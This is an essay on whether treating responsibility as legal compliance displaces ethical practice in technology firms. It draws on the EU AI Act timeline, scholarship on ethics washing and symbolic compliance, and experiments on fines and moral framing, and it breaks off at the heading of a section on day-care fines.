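# Responsibility as compliance: does meeting the legal minimum displace ethical practice in technology firms?

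## What it means to treat responsibility as compliance

Staff who treat responsibility as compliance count a product as responsible once it satisfies the law and the company's written policies. The legal minimum is narrower than compliance in this sense, because it covers only what the law requires. Critics see this approach in many technology firms and argue that it leads them to stop looking for harms that no rule covers. Defenders answer that most firms did little ethical work until a law required them to pay for it. Scholars had much the same argument about American civil rights law before they had it about AI.

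In a hypothetical example, a company that treats responsibility as compliance is about to add a chatbot to an app that teenagers use. Two lawyers check that younger users have a parent's consent, that the company stores conversations lawfully and deletes them on schedule, and that the privacy notice mentions the chatbot. The feature passes, and the product manager sets a launch date. Nobody asks whether a lonely fourteen-year-old might come to depend on the chatbot, or whether the team tuned it to keep conversations going. The lawyers did their job, but the review form doesn't include either question.

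In beyond-compliance practice, a firm works to find or reduce harm in ways that no law or policy requires. For example, a designer might spend two weeks asking young testers how they felt when they could not reach a chatbot. Responsible AI (RAI) is the industry's name for work on the fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and social effects of AI systems. The term covers both the designer's interviews and a lawyer's compliance checklist, so a firm with forty RAI staff may be doing a great deal of beyond-compliance work or none.

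The word "ethics" is just as ambiguous. In Data & Society's *Too Big a Word*, Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf found four meanings in use around technology companies: moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance. An outsider who asks whether anyone should sell companionship to children is asking about moral justice, and Moss and Metcalf judge that a company's own staff, including those hired to work on ethics, are least equipped for such questions. They also show that the law can conflict with ethical practice as well as require less than it. A data scientist who corrects a biased algorithm by giving the disadvantaged group special treatment might be breaking the law.

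### Ethics in place of law, and law in place of ethics

The better-known complaint about technology firms is ethics washing, which means publicising ethical commitments that do not change what the firm builds or sells. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics becoming "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". Wagner (2018) gives an early example in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*. On a conference panel, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. In this case, talk of ethics took the place of obeying an existing law. Wagner's broader complaint was that policy makers had begun to treat ethics as the soft alternative to passing new laws.

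A firm that treats responsibility as compliance does the reverse and offers law in place of ethics. The company in the chatbot case makes no boasts. It obeys the law, can prove it, and considers the matter closed. In *Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads*, Morar, Nystrom and Kay looked for this attitude in companies' published documents. They reported heavy use of "compliance vocabulary", meaning wording that moves responsibility for monitoring ethics from the company to something else, such as a government or the AI system itself. Google's 2018 principles, for instance, promise respect for "legal norms in the countries where we operate", and Amazon's account of its image-recognition product Rekognition implied, on their reading, that lawful conduct is ethical conduct. The evidence is thin, because Morar and colleagues give no counts, they concede that Google's principles are not entirely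 about compliance, and a company's published wording may have little to do with how its engineers make decisions.

Ethics washing and compliance-only responsibility call for different remedies. Binding law is the obvious answer to ethics washing. But where firms already treat responsibility as compliance, more law of the same sort may just lengthen the checklist, while an appeal to voluntary ethics risks bringing ethics washing back. A single firm can also do both at once, with a page of values for the public and a legal sign-off for the engineers. Elettra Bietti, writing in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of a computing journal, sought a middle course between ethics washing and "ethics bashing", the habit of dismissing ethical reasoning altogether because companies have abused it.

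### Three claims and a rival explanation

Critics of compliance-only responsibility tend to make three claims together, about framing, displacement and symbols, though any one of them can be true while the others are false.

The framing claim is that compliance narrows the questions people ask. *Beyond Bias and Compliance* (2023) describes this as confining ethics to what is permissible when the question should be what is good, and adds that fixed standards leave out new problems as they arise. Once the team has settled whether the chatbot's data storage is lawful, it may never think to ask about dependence. To test the claim, a researcher has to compare what similar people notice when the same choice is presented as a legal matter and when it is not. Experiments can do this better than interviews, because people cannot easily report a question that never occurred to them.

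Displacement concerns time, money and authority. Suppose the designer has thought of dependence and wants to run the interviews, but the quarter's research hours have gone into documenting data flows, and only the legal department can delay a launch. The interviews do not happen, even though nobody's thinking has narrowed. Budgets, staff lists and records of who may veto a release can all help test this claim, but a falling share of the budget is weak evidence. If an ethics team spends its whole budget on beyond-compliance work, and a new law then leads the firm to double that budget and spend half of it on compliance, the share for beyond-compliance work drops from all to half while the amount does not change.

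The claim about symbols is that people mistake a firm's documents for results. Its main source is the sociologist Lauren Edelman, whose book *Working Law* (2016) traces what employers did after Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed workplace discrimination in very general terms. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of the book, recounts how employers set up grievance procedures, diversity training and written performance ratings, and how judges gradually came to accept these as proof of good faith. In two 1998 decisions, the Supreme Court approved grievance procedures as a defence in certain harassment cases. A company could promote men at twice the rate of women and still satisfy a court if it required the training and recorded the ratings.

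Symbolic compliance means adopting policies, roles and documents that look like obedience to a law but leave the regulated practice unchanged. Edelman uses the term "legal endogeneity" for the wider process in which regulated firms' own procedures come to define what the law is taken to require. Dobbin calls her evidence overwhelming but grants that symbolic measures sometimes do promote opportunity. Edelman's evidence comes from employment, however. To learn whether software firms behave the same way, outsiders would need to measure what their products do and compare it with what the firms promise in their paperwork.

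Decoupling, an older and broader idea, is a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy and then keep those structures separate from what their members do. Decoupling can occur without a legal requirement. A voluntary AI principle that no engineer consults is also decoupled, and it becomes ethics washing if the company advertises it.

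Critics who say that the law made things worse are comparing the firm with a version of itself that would have done better. The rival explanation is that the firm would have done nothing without the law. On this view, nobody in the chatbot case was going to discuss dependence anyway, and the legal review at least secured the parents' consent. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, quotes a senior researcher at a technology company on what happens when staff see an ethics process as a roadblock without value: "people literally will not do it, because they do not have to". Green cites the remark to show how companies subordinate ethics to business, but it supports the rival explanation at least as well. Moss and Metcalf defend procedure, arguing that compliance is a company's main way of making everyone take part and making someone decide, and that the bolder aims of moral justice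 are probably out of reach without it.

A firm that complies and does nothing further looks the same under either explanation. To tell them apart, we have to observe the same firm before and after a law, or similar firms with and without one. Even then, the baseline is debatable. In Dobbin's summary, Edelman asks whether the country might have been better off if the 1964 Act had failed, since activists might have kept fighting and won a stronger one. On that view, the alternative to a weak law is a better law some years later, and company records can't show whether it would have passed.

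### From compliance programmes to the EU AI Act

American corporations had been turning public demands into procedures for decades before anyone asked them for ethical AI. They responded to civil rights law with grievance procedures and diversity seminars. After the accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made executives answerable for their companies' accounts. Corporations responded with ethics codes. According to Dobbin, they left the writing to consultants, who produced generic codes with no means of enforcement.

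Technology firms began with voluntary promises. In 2016, Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body for best practice. Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, which found two from 2014 and sixteen from 2018. Another analysis, from 2019, found 84 sets of guidelines worldwide. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (Tan and Hoffmann, 2026) reports that an inventory kept by the organisation AlgorithmWatch reached more than 165, most of them from 2017 to 2019.

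Critics suspected that companies adopted ethics guidelines to keep legislators away. Thomas Metzinger, one of four ethicists on the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, was asked to draft "red lines" that AI applications should not cross, and Green reports that industry representatives removed them. Tan and Hoffmann's account is stronger evidence than any critic's because they work for the engineering company ABB. They list preventing unnecessary legislation among the common goals of such guidelines, along with winning customers' trust and building an image of trustworthiness. They also report that AlgorithmWatch has since stopped updating its inventory of guidelines, partly because companies were issuing fewer of them. Attention had by then moved to legislation, so the timing is consistent with the claim that legal compliance displaces ethical practice, but it is equally consistent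 with the simpler explanation that guidelines meant to prevent a law lose their purpose once the law exists.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations collect, use and store the personal data of people in the EU. Wagner described it that year as the stronger, rights-based approach, while the European Commission was still preparing ethics guidelines for AI. New York City later passed Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits test whether a tool's outcomes differ between groups of people. The EU AI Act, proposed by the Commission in 2021 and in force since 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for those who build or deploy them.

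Only part of the AI Act applies as of December 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply that August. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The provisions listed up to and including 2 December 2026 now apply.

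| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibited practices; the duty concerning staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the duties already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark synthetic content, for certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
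| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The amendment also changed the legal minimum. Firms once had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now need only take measures to support its development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A new article lets firms process sensitive personal data, under safeguards, to find and correct bias in systems outside the high-risk class, but explicitly does not require them to do so. Looking for such bias is therefore beyond-compliance practice.

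Technical standards will matter as much as the text of the Act, because a high-risk system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies have missed two deadlines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing with updates to October 2026, reports that one such standard has been published. It covers quality management, meaning a provider's procedures. Edelman's account of the American courts is a reason to watch whether assessors will examine what the systems do as well as those procedures.

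For the invented chatbot, the Act would mainly require the company to tell users that they are talking to a machine. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses, but lists nothing like this chatbot. Since February 2025, however, the Act has prohibited the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, including age, and a lawyer could argue that this ban covers a feature built to make adolescents dependent. If the argument holds, the two reviewers checked less than the law requires, and the company had a compliance problem as well as an ethical one.

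## The argument that obeying the law is not enough, and the replies

The philosophical case against compliance-only responsibility rests on the limits of law. Its steps are these:

1. Law lags behind technology.
2. Even up-to-date law has gaps and leaves firms discretion.
3. Law covers harms that someone can prove and assign to a particular firm, and does badly with diffuse social ones.
4. Firms help to write the law that binds them.
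5. So a firm that asks only what the law requires will miss harm that it could have foreseen.

All four premises contain a good deal of truth, but each needs trimming, and the conclusion does not follow from them without help.

### Lag, gaps and discretion

Deepfakes show how far the law can lag behind technology. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, Floridi (2018) named deepfake software as an example of a technology that might require updating the GDPR. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent came in December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Privacy and criminal law covered some uses of such software meanwhile, but a company that sold it and waited for a rule about AI could have waited eight years.

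Legislators can also create a lag by postponing rules they have already passed. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU's postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of them were due to apply. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards and guidelines before the requirements bind them. Until December 2027, a company that sells a CV-sorting tool can read what legislators expect of it and put off much of the work. Discrimination law still applies to the tool, but the company could hardly call any remaining harm unforeseeable.

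The complaint that law lags behind technology is weaker for general laws than for specific ones. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, point out that AI companies in Europe are already subject to the GDPR, the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Digital Services Act, even where the AI Act does not apply. Salomé Viljoen, a legal scholar writing in *Technology Ethics in Action*, thinks that critics who blame the absence of law are wrong about the cause. She notes that sexual harassment at Uber's headquarters was illegal, while harsh contract terms for its drivers were not. On her account, the law permitted those terms rather than failing to reach them. Passing laws faster would therefore help only where legislators want to close a gap.

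Even where a rule applies, it defines only what a firm may not do. Floridi compares regulation to the rules of a game, which specify the legal moves but not which of them are good. The AI Act also leaves a lot to companies' own judgement. Providers of high-risk systems must evaluate the risks that may emerge, and Kaminski and Selbst complain that nobody yet knows what most of the substantive requirements will involve. In hiring and most other listed areas that affect people's rights, providers certify their own systems. Some are even allowed to conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, as long as they document the assessment.

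Discretion supports the argument but also weakens it. Providers of high-risk systems have a legal duty to evaluate risks, and a provider that takes this duty seriously has to look for possible harms. Even a firm that asks only what the law requires will therefore find that it must also ask what could go wrong. The argument is less open to this objection for products that are not classed as high-risk, which may well include the hypothetical chatbot for teenagers.

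### Diffuse harms

Suppose that teenagers across a country sleep half an hour less than they did ten years ago, and that forty apps each contribute a little to the loss. No teenager could prove in court how much of her lost sleep each app caused. Lawsuits handle such harm badly because a claimant usually has to show that a particular defendant caused her injury. But regulators can act without a claimant. Kaminski and Selbst describe the AI Act as risk regulation, which addresses harm before it happens and in total across a population. The third premise is therefore too broad if it is meant to cover all law.

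Risk regulation works best on countable harms. Kaminski and Selbst argue that the Act relies on a quantified idea of risk, but that human rights violations are mostly hard to count. They also object that it treats AI systems as products, like lifts or toys, when many are closer to bureaucracies that make decisions about people. Outside bodies assess many of the systems that affect physical safety, but most providers of systems that affect fundamental rights do their own assessments.

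The AI Act gives people who suffer harm almost no rights comparable to those under the GDPR, which lets a person complain to an authority and go to court. The European Commission also withdrew a planned directive on AI liability in February 2025. Harms that are both widely spread and hard to measure, such as dependence on a chatbot, are therefore the most likely to escape European law.

Setting up an ethics body does not solve this problem. Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, rules on whether particular posts may stay up. Bietti, in *Technology Ethics in Action*, argues that the board directs attention to single posts and leaves Facebook free to design its News Feed, the ranked stream of posts that each user sees. If she is right, voluntary ethics can miss diffuse harm for much the same reason that lawsuits do.

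### Firms' part in writing the law

Companies influence AI law partly by ordinary lobbying. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, cite a count in which the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. They mainly examine a less familiar method, the use of technology that protects people and also keeps regulation away from the company that deploys it. They borrow the idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how developers designed file-sharing networks to get around copyright law.

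Some of these techniques help a company avoid existing laws. End-to-end encryption stops a messaging company from reading its users' messages, which protects the users and spares the company the cost of answering government demands for those messages. Synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones) can protect the privacy of the people in the original dataset. It also gives a company grounds to argue that it never "collected" personal data and that privacy law does not apply.

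Companies use other techniques to shape laws that legislators are still writing. In 2021 Google asked the EU to make clear that the AI Act did not cover open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify, arguing that such software was critical to innovation. The final Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to a Californian safety bill by saying that the science of testing AI models was young, and that this was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". According to Yew and Judge, such statements are convenient for companies, which present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature to support binding rules.

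Google asked for an exemption and later got one, but this does not prove that the request led to the exemption. Yew and Judge also do not argue that the protective techniques are ineffective. Amodei's point may also be correct. Kaminski and Selbst, who have no product to defend, note that some European countries had data protection laws for decades before the GDPR, while the AI Act took three years to draft and may lack comparable public support.

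Influence over a law can continue after it passes. Kaminski and Selbst call the AI Act a "legal exoskeleton", with binding duties and large fines around a soft interior. Much of that interior consists of technical standards, which the EU has asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write. Kaminski and Selbst warn that the Act could turn out to be quite permissive and that the standards may reflect power politics. Legal endogeneity, which Edelman traced in employment law, would then add further influence.

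If firms shape the law, its omissions are more likely to fall where they save somebody money. A firm that lobbied for an exemption also has weak grounds for citing it as society's considered judgment of its product.

### Hard and soft ethics

The conclusion needs two assumptions beyond the four premises. The first is that some lawful harm is foreseeable, which is easy to accept given the postponed rules on hiring tools. The second is that a firm has a duty to look for lawful harm and prevent it. Someone who thinks a company owes society nothing beyond obeying the law can accept all four premises and still see no failure of responsibility.

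Floridi gives that duty a place by distinguishing hard ethics from soft ethics. Hard ethics is moral reasoning about what the law should be. People engage in it when they help to draft a rule, lobby for a better one or defy a bad one, as Rosa Parks did when she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. In hard ethics, an act can be both obligatory and illegal. Soft ethics takes the existing law as given and asks what a person or firm ought to do beyond what it requires. Since soft ethics applies after compliance, it never obliges anyone to break the law. Floridi puts this as "ought implies may", by analogy with the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

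Moss and Metcalf describe a data scientist who might break the law by correcting a biased algorithm. Soft ethics does not permit her to make an illegal correction, but she can look for a lawful one. She can also campaign to change the law, which is hard ethics.

Soft ethics is appropriate only where the law is already morally decent. Floridi thinks the EU meets this condition, but he considers it a mistake to rely on soft ethics where governments disregard human rights, and he names China, North Korea and Russia as examples. The condition is a problem for large technology firms, because the more a firm has shaped a law, the less it can treat that law as a sound starting point. Because lobbying belongs to hard ethics, a firm that runs a generous voluntary programme while lobbying for exemptions is accountable for both.

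He says that compliance is "necessary but insufficient". He also thinks that ethics would help organisations to spot socially acceptable opportunities and avoid expensive scandals. Google funded the research, as the article discloses.

Three years later, Floridi (2021) concluded in *The End of an Era* that self-regulation had failed and that law should replace it, "the sooner, the better". The article looks back on a period in which he sat on two Google advisory councils, one of them very short-lived. He kept the idea of soft ethics, giving the example of an employer who pays staff more than the law requires. Together, the two articles hold that firms should do more than the law requires, but that nobody should rely on them to do so.

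### Democracy, evasion and competition

The company with the chatbot for teenagers could do more than the law requires by alerting parents whenever a child discusses sexuality with the chatbot. Some parents would be grateful, but others would be appalled, as would many of the children. Unelected staff would have settled a question that divides the country, and users could not vote them out. On a matter like this, a firm that stops at the legal minimum may be showing proper restraint.

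The human-rights expert Paul Nemitz, whom Bietti quotes in *Technology Ethics in Action*, asks which of the challenges of AI society can in good conscience leave to ethics, and which need enforceable rules made through a democratic process. His question raises a strong objection to companies that impose their own answers to contested moral questions, but it has less force against companies that only look for harm. Interviewing teenagers about dependence, for example, imposes nothing on anyone, and a legislature could use the results. The absence of a law is also not always a legislature's decision, since it may never have considered the matter. The objection also assumes that elected representatives wrote the rules, but in the AI Act they left much of the detail to standards bodies.

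Wagner supports his complaint that ethics has become a soft alternative to law with the European Commission's 2018 announcement that it would base guidelines for AI ethics on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asks why the Commission did not simply call for those rights to be implemented. Under the guidelines they became "potential fundamental rights", which nobody could enforce in court. He thinks the Commission was likely to make them binding only after companies had violated them often and publicly, which gave anyone who wanted strong rights a perverse reason to hope for violations.

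Later events only partly fit his account. The AI Act followed, and Floridi, a member of the expert group behind the guidelines, credits the group with providing the Act's ethical framework. The guidelines may have delayed legislation, helped prepare it, or both.

Wagner does not ask firms to stop at the law. He sets out six minimum conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously:

- outsiders take part early and regularly;
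- someone independent oversees the work;
- the firm explains how and why it reached its decisions;
- it keeps to a stable and justified list of standards;
- ethics does not replace human rights;
- the firm states what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

Voluntary codes that lack such backing have a poor record. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues, which found no evidence that the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics influenced how 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers resolved ethical dilemmas. Corrêa and colleagues add that doctors can lose their licences for misconduct, whereas programmers generally don't need a licence. However, the experiment tested only the effect of a written code, so it is little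 evidence of what staff would do if they had time to look for harm and the authority to stop a launch.

Even a sincere firm may achieve little alone. Suppose ten chatbot companies each have a tenth of the teenage market. If one redesigns its product so that it causes no dependence, and half its users leave for more engaging rivals, the company has protected a twentieth of the market. A law that halves the harm at all ten companies does ten times as much good and gives users no reason to switch.

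Economic theory supports this reasoning only under certain conditions. In the model in *Incentives and Ethics*, more ethical firms are likely to have a smaller market share when something constrains prices, but a larger one when the market sets them. Many consumer apps are free, which resembles a constrained price, so ethical firms may face the greatest competitive disadvantage in the kind of product that teenagers use. The model also implies that companies behave more ethically than their owners want only when the decision-makers earn rents, which are roughly rewards above what it would take to keep them in their jobs. If so, a rich, dominant firm has more room to go beyond compliance than a start-up running out of money.

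Competitors do not always exploit a cautious firm, either. In June 2020 IBM announced it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft made similar announcements soon afterwards. Bietti attributes the announcements to political pressure after George Floyd's death rather than to the companies' internal ethics processes.

A legal minimum that binds every firm may well do more than good conduct by a few, but it matters how much the law requires. Viljoen describes how Microsoft refused to sell facial recognition to Californian police and endorsed federal regulation, while arguing against a ban. Regulation short of a ban would stop the most obvious abuses and make the rest of the business look legitimate. She finds the same pattern at Uber. After the scandals of 2017, the company hired a former US attorney general to investigate its workplace culture, adopted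 governance reforms and removed its chief executive, but kept the pricing methods that drivers had complained about. These are one scholar's readings of two companies, but they show how a firm can use lawfulness, as well as ethics, to deflect criticism.

### Bietti's defence of ethics

*From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) described the word "ethics" as "under siege" in technology policy. Bietti's fuller 2021 article argues that critics would be wrong to drop the language of ethics and talk only about law, even if companies abuse that language.

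She considers most corporate ethics programmes a façade. They change little, because the company pays for them and makes the final decision. They also tend to be poor moral inquiry, because staff are not allowed to question the business itself. For example, reviewers might ask a team to fix a facial recognition system that makes more errors on black faces, but they have no power to ask whether the police should use it. Even useful work can do damage if it persuades the public that a dangerous product is now acceptable.

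Bietti's central point is that all of these criticisms are moral ones. Calling an ethics board a sham or a law too weak means judging it by a moral standard. Critics who reject ethics itself along with the corporate imitation of it therefore lose their grounds for preferring one law to another. She also rejects Nemitz's sharp division between ethics and law. Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, she argues that people cannot interpret or apply law without making moral commitments, so settling a question by law still involves ethics.

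Her case does not depend on Dworkin's theory, which complicates the argument about compliance. Legal positivists, whom she opposes, hold that what the law is and what it morally ought to be are separate questions. They can easily accept that obedience is not enough, because in their view an act can be lawful without being right. Dworkin holds that the law contains moral principles as well as rules. A firm that fully complied with both would already be doing some of what critics call ethics, which would narrow the gap between compliance and responsibility.

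Bietti concludes that serious ethical work on technology should happen mainly outside companies and that companies should not be its main funders. Her defence of ethics therefore gives little support to a firm that wants the public to trust its in-house ethics team.

### Insufficient law and displaced ethics

If firms have some duty to avoid harm that the law allows, the argument shows that a firm can obey the law and still fail in its responsibilities. Two companies can obey every rule that applies to them, and one can still cause harm that the other foresaw and prevented. The replies do not refute this. Those who call for stronger law must think that present law permits something it should not. Nemitz's question casts doubt on whether firms should fill the gap between law and responsibility, and competitive pressure casts doubt on whether they can, but the gap still exists.

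Even if obeying the law is not enough, it doesn't follow that a focus on law reduces ethical work. A driver can keep to the speed limit and still go too fast for fog, but that doesn't show that speed limits make drivers careless in fog. They might, if drivers come to think that keeping to the limit is their whole duty. They might also make drivers more attentive to speed in general, and finding out which is true would require observing drivers.

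A company that hires ten privacy lawyers may stop asking about anything other than privacy, or the lawyers may notice other harms and have enough standing to raise them. A rule may also strengthen the moral motives that staff already had, or weaken them, which economists call crowding out. Even if the law lags behind technology, has gaps and is shaped by lobbying, that doesn't show whether these effects help or harm ethical practice.

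## Experiments on rules, penalties and moral motivation

Whether a legal requirement helps or harms ethical practice depends partly on how it affects the motives of the people who must follow it. A penalty can weaken their moral motivation, an effect called crowding out, and if it does so enough, they may behave worse than if nobody had regulated them. A rule can also strengthen moral motivation, which is called crowding in. Legislators usually assume that a penalty adds to whatever reasons people already had for behaving well. Researchers have looked for both effects, often using hypothetical factories and fines, though the best-known study involved real parents who collected their children late.

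### A simple model of crowding out

Suppose that an engineer can skip a safety check before a product launch. Her motive to do the check is the sum of two things:

motive = moral cost of skipping + (chance of a fine × size of the fine)

Her moral cost is how much skipping the check would trouble her, measured on the same scale as the fine. It is 10 before any law exists. Then a law makes the check compulsory and sets a fine of 300 for skipping it. She starts to think of the check as a legal matter, and her moral cost falls to 4.

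| Situation | Moral cost | Expected fine | Total motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Law with a 1% chance of a fine | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Law with a 5% chance of a fine | 4 | 15 | 19 |

If skipping the check would save her work worth 8, she does the check when there is no law, skips it under the weakly enforced law, and does it again once the chance of a fine reaches 5%. At a 2% chance, the law leaves her incentive to do the check unchanged, because the expected fine of 6 offsets the drop of 6 in the moral cost of skipping it. New York City's weak enforcement of Local Law 144, its bias-audit law, suggests that a chance at the low end of this range is realistic.

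The weak law worsens the behavior only of people who would save between 7 and 10. An engineer who would save 5 does the check in all three situations, and one who would save 25 never does it. For a colleague who never felt any moral cost, even the weak law raises the total from 0 to 3. Much of the dispute about compliance is about how much moral cost staff felt to begin with. Critics assume something like 10, while defenders of regulation assume something close to 0.

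The new law could also raise the moral cost. If the engineer takes the law as a sign that skipped checks have hurt people, her moral cost might go from 10 to 12, and even a 1% chance of a fine would then bring the total to 15. If legislators later repeal the law and she goes back to seeing the check as an ethical matter, her moral cost returns to 10. If she still sees it as a legal matter, her moral cost stays at 4 and there is no fine, which is worse than any row of the table.

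### Fines and the frame of a decision

A decision frame is how a person classifies a choice, for example as ethical, legal or commercial. In the model, the change of frame causes the harm. *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reported evidence for such a change. It presented three studies of how surveillance and penalties affect cooperation in dilemmas. In the pollution scenario, the participant manages a plant and decides how much to run equipment that is costly to operate but protects health and the environment.

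In Tenbrunsel and Messick's first two studies, a weak system of penalties produced less cooperation than no penalties at all. In the second study, they also found that penalties prompted participants to see their decision as a business one rather than an ethical one. They call this a signalling effect, because people infer from the existence of a penalty what sort of choice they face.

The third study supported the second part of their theory, the processing effect. Once people have settled on a frame, it determines what they pay attention to, including whether they consider the strength of the penalty. A person in a business frame works out whether the fine is worth risking, while someone in an ethical frame has less reason to. On this account, the simple model needs correcting because the expected fine matters mainly to people who have already stopped seeing the choice as an ethical one.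 A regulator who introduces a token fine may therefore push people into a business frame, where they will notice how small the fine is.

Critics of technology firms complain that staff treat responsibility as a legal matter, which is different from treating it as a business matter. The finding about business frames would not apply to a person who obeys a rule because it is the law, without calculating the odds of getting caught.

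### Doing the minimum and doing more

In the model, compliance is all or nothing, but the critics worry about firms that do only what the law requires. Sooy (2016), in *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, gave participants a choice between breaking a rule, meeting it and going beyond it. The 480 participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They averaged about 14 years of work experience, and two thirds had supervised other people.

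Some participants were given Tenbrunsel and Messick's pollution scenario, with a regulation that the equipment must run at least 80% of the time. The others played an underwriter who had bad news about a company whose shares her firm was about to sell. She could disclose the news clearly, hide it in legalistic language that satisfied the rules, or say nothing.

Of the 251 people who played plant managers, 152 set the equipment to exactly 80%, the legal minimum, and 49 set it to 100%. Very few chose anything from 83% to 99%. Most participants treated the minimum as the target, as critics of compliance would expect. But every participant faced the 80% rule, so the experiment can't show whether they would have run the equipment more or less without it.

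After making their decision, participants picked the label that best described it from a list Sooy took from Tenbrunsel and Messick. He grouped the answers as ethical, business or legal, and other.

| How participants classified the decision | Met the minimum | Went beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 33.0% | 65.4% |
| Business or legal | 71.4% | 17.6% |

The gap is large, but it does not show that the frame caused the choice. Someone who has just given up a bonus to eliminate all the pollution has good reason to call the decision ethical afterwards. The table also can't show whether people who think about law behave like people who think about money, because Sooy combined the business and legal answers.

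His random assignments are better evidence of cause and effect. Some participants expected that a manager caught breaking the rule would have to admit fault in public. Others expected a settlement without any admission, which is how the US securities regulator resolves most of its cases. Where the penalty fell on the manager personally, about half of those who would have to admit fault went beyond the minimum, compared with about a third of those who would not. They were also more likely to call the decision ethical: 41% compared with 27% when fines were strong, and 52% compared with 31% when fines were weak. So a penalty can strengthen moral motivation if it includes public blame as well as a fine.

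Larger and more likely fines, by contrast, raised the share of participants who obeyed the rule from 91.6% to 96.1%, but the share who went beyond it hardly changed, from 39.6% to 40.4%. If firms respond the same way, higher fines will bring more of them up to the legal minimum but do little to make them exceed it.

Even so, more than nine in ten obeyed under weak fines, when breaking the rule paid better. The underwriter, for example, could protect $25,000 of her own pay by risking a 5% chance of a $25,000 fine. Most people may have a strong moral motive, but obeying cost participants nothing, because the bonuses were imaginary and everyone received a dollar whatever they chose. Sooy also had no group without penalties, so could not check the earlier finding that weak penalties do worse than none.

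In *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations*, Huo and Sooy ran an experiment with real money, putting 369 participants in groups of one manager, one coworker and one investor. The manager and coworker earned a profit for their firm, and the manager decided how much of it to pass on to the investor. The regulation entitled the investor to all of it, but a manager risked an audit and a fine only by diverting more than 20%. Managers could therefore follow the spirit of the rule, stay just within the limit that the regulator enforced, or exceed that limit.

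In Huo and Sooy's experiment, the fine would hit only the manager in some groups and both the manager and a coworker in others. When it would hit both, more managers did only the enforced minimum and fewer handed over everything, while about the same number broke the rule. These managers expressed concern for their coworkers but not for the investors, whom the regulation was meant to protect. Huo and Sooy argue that a manager who has protected a colleague can feel decent about short-changing an outsider.

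That is close to what critics describe in technology firms, where a team that has saved the company from a fine may feel that it has also done right by users. Fines for breaking technology law also usually fall on the company. However, only 123 participants were managers, and Huo and Sooy divided them by the size of the fine as well as by whether it fell on the manager or the firm. In Sooy's larger study with imaginary payoffs, the share who went beyond the minimum was almost the same when penalties fell on the firm (39.3%) as when they fell on the manager (40.7%). The participants who played coworkers and investors guessed that firm-wide fines would make managers more generous, so intuition may be a poor guide to designing such penalties.

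*It's Just Business* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, 2022) compared business and ethical frames and showed that the frame changes how much people mislead others. A second study found that the two frames also differ in how much people weigh costs against benefits, how much they care about others, and how abstractly they think about the situation.

In three further studies, Rees and colleagues manipulated these ways of thinking directly and could either reduce or increase misrepresentation, so the effect of a business frame is not fixed. A company could perhaps keep its legal review and restore concern for others by adding a question about whom the product might hurt. But this suggestion extrapolates from studies of deception, and it may not apply to designers who fail to think of a harm, since they are not deceiving anyone.

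### The day-care fines

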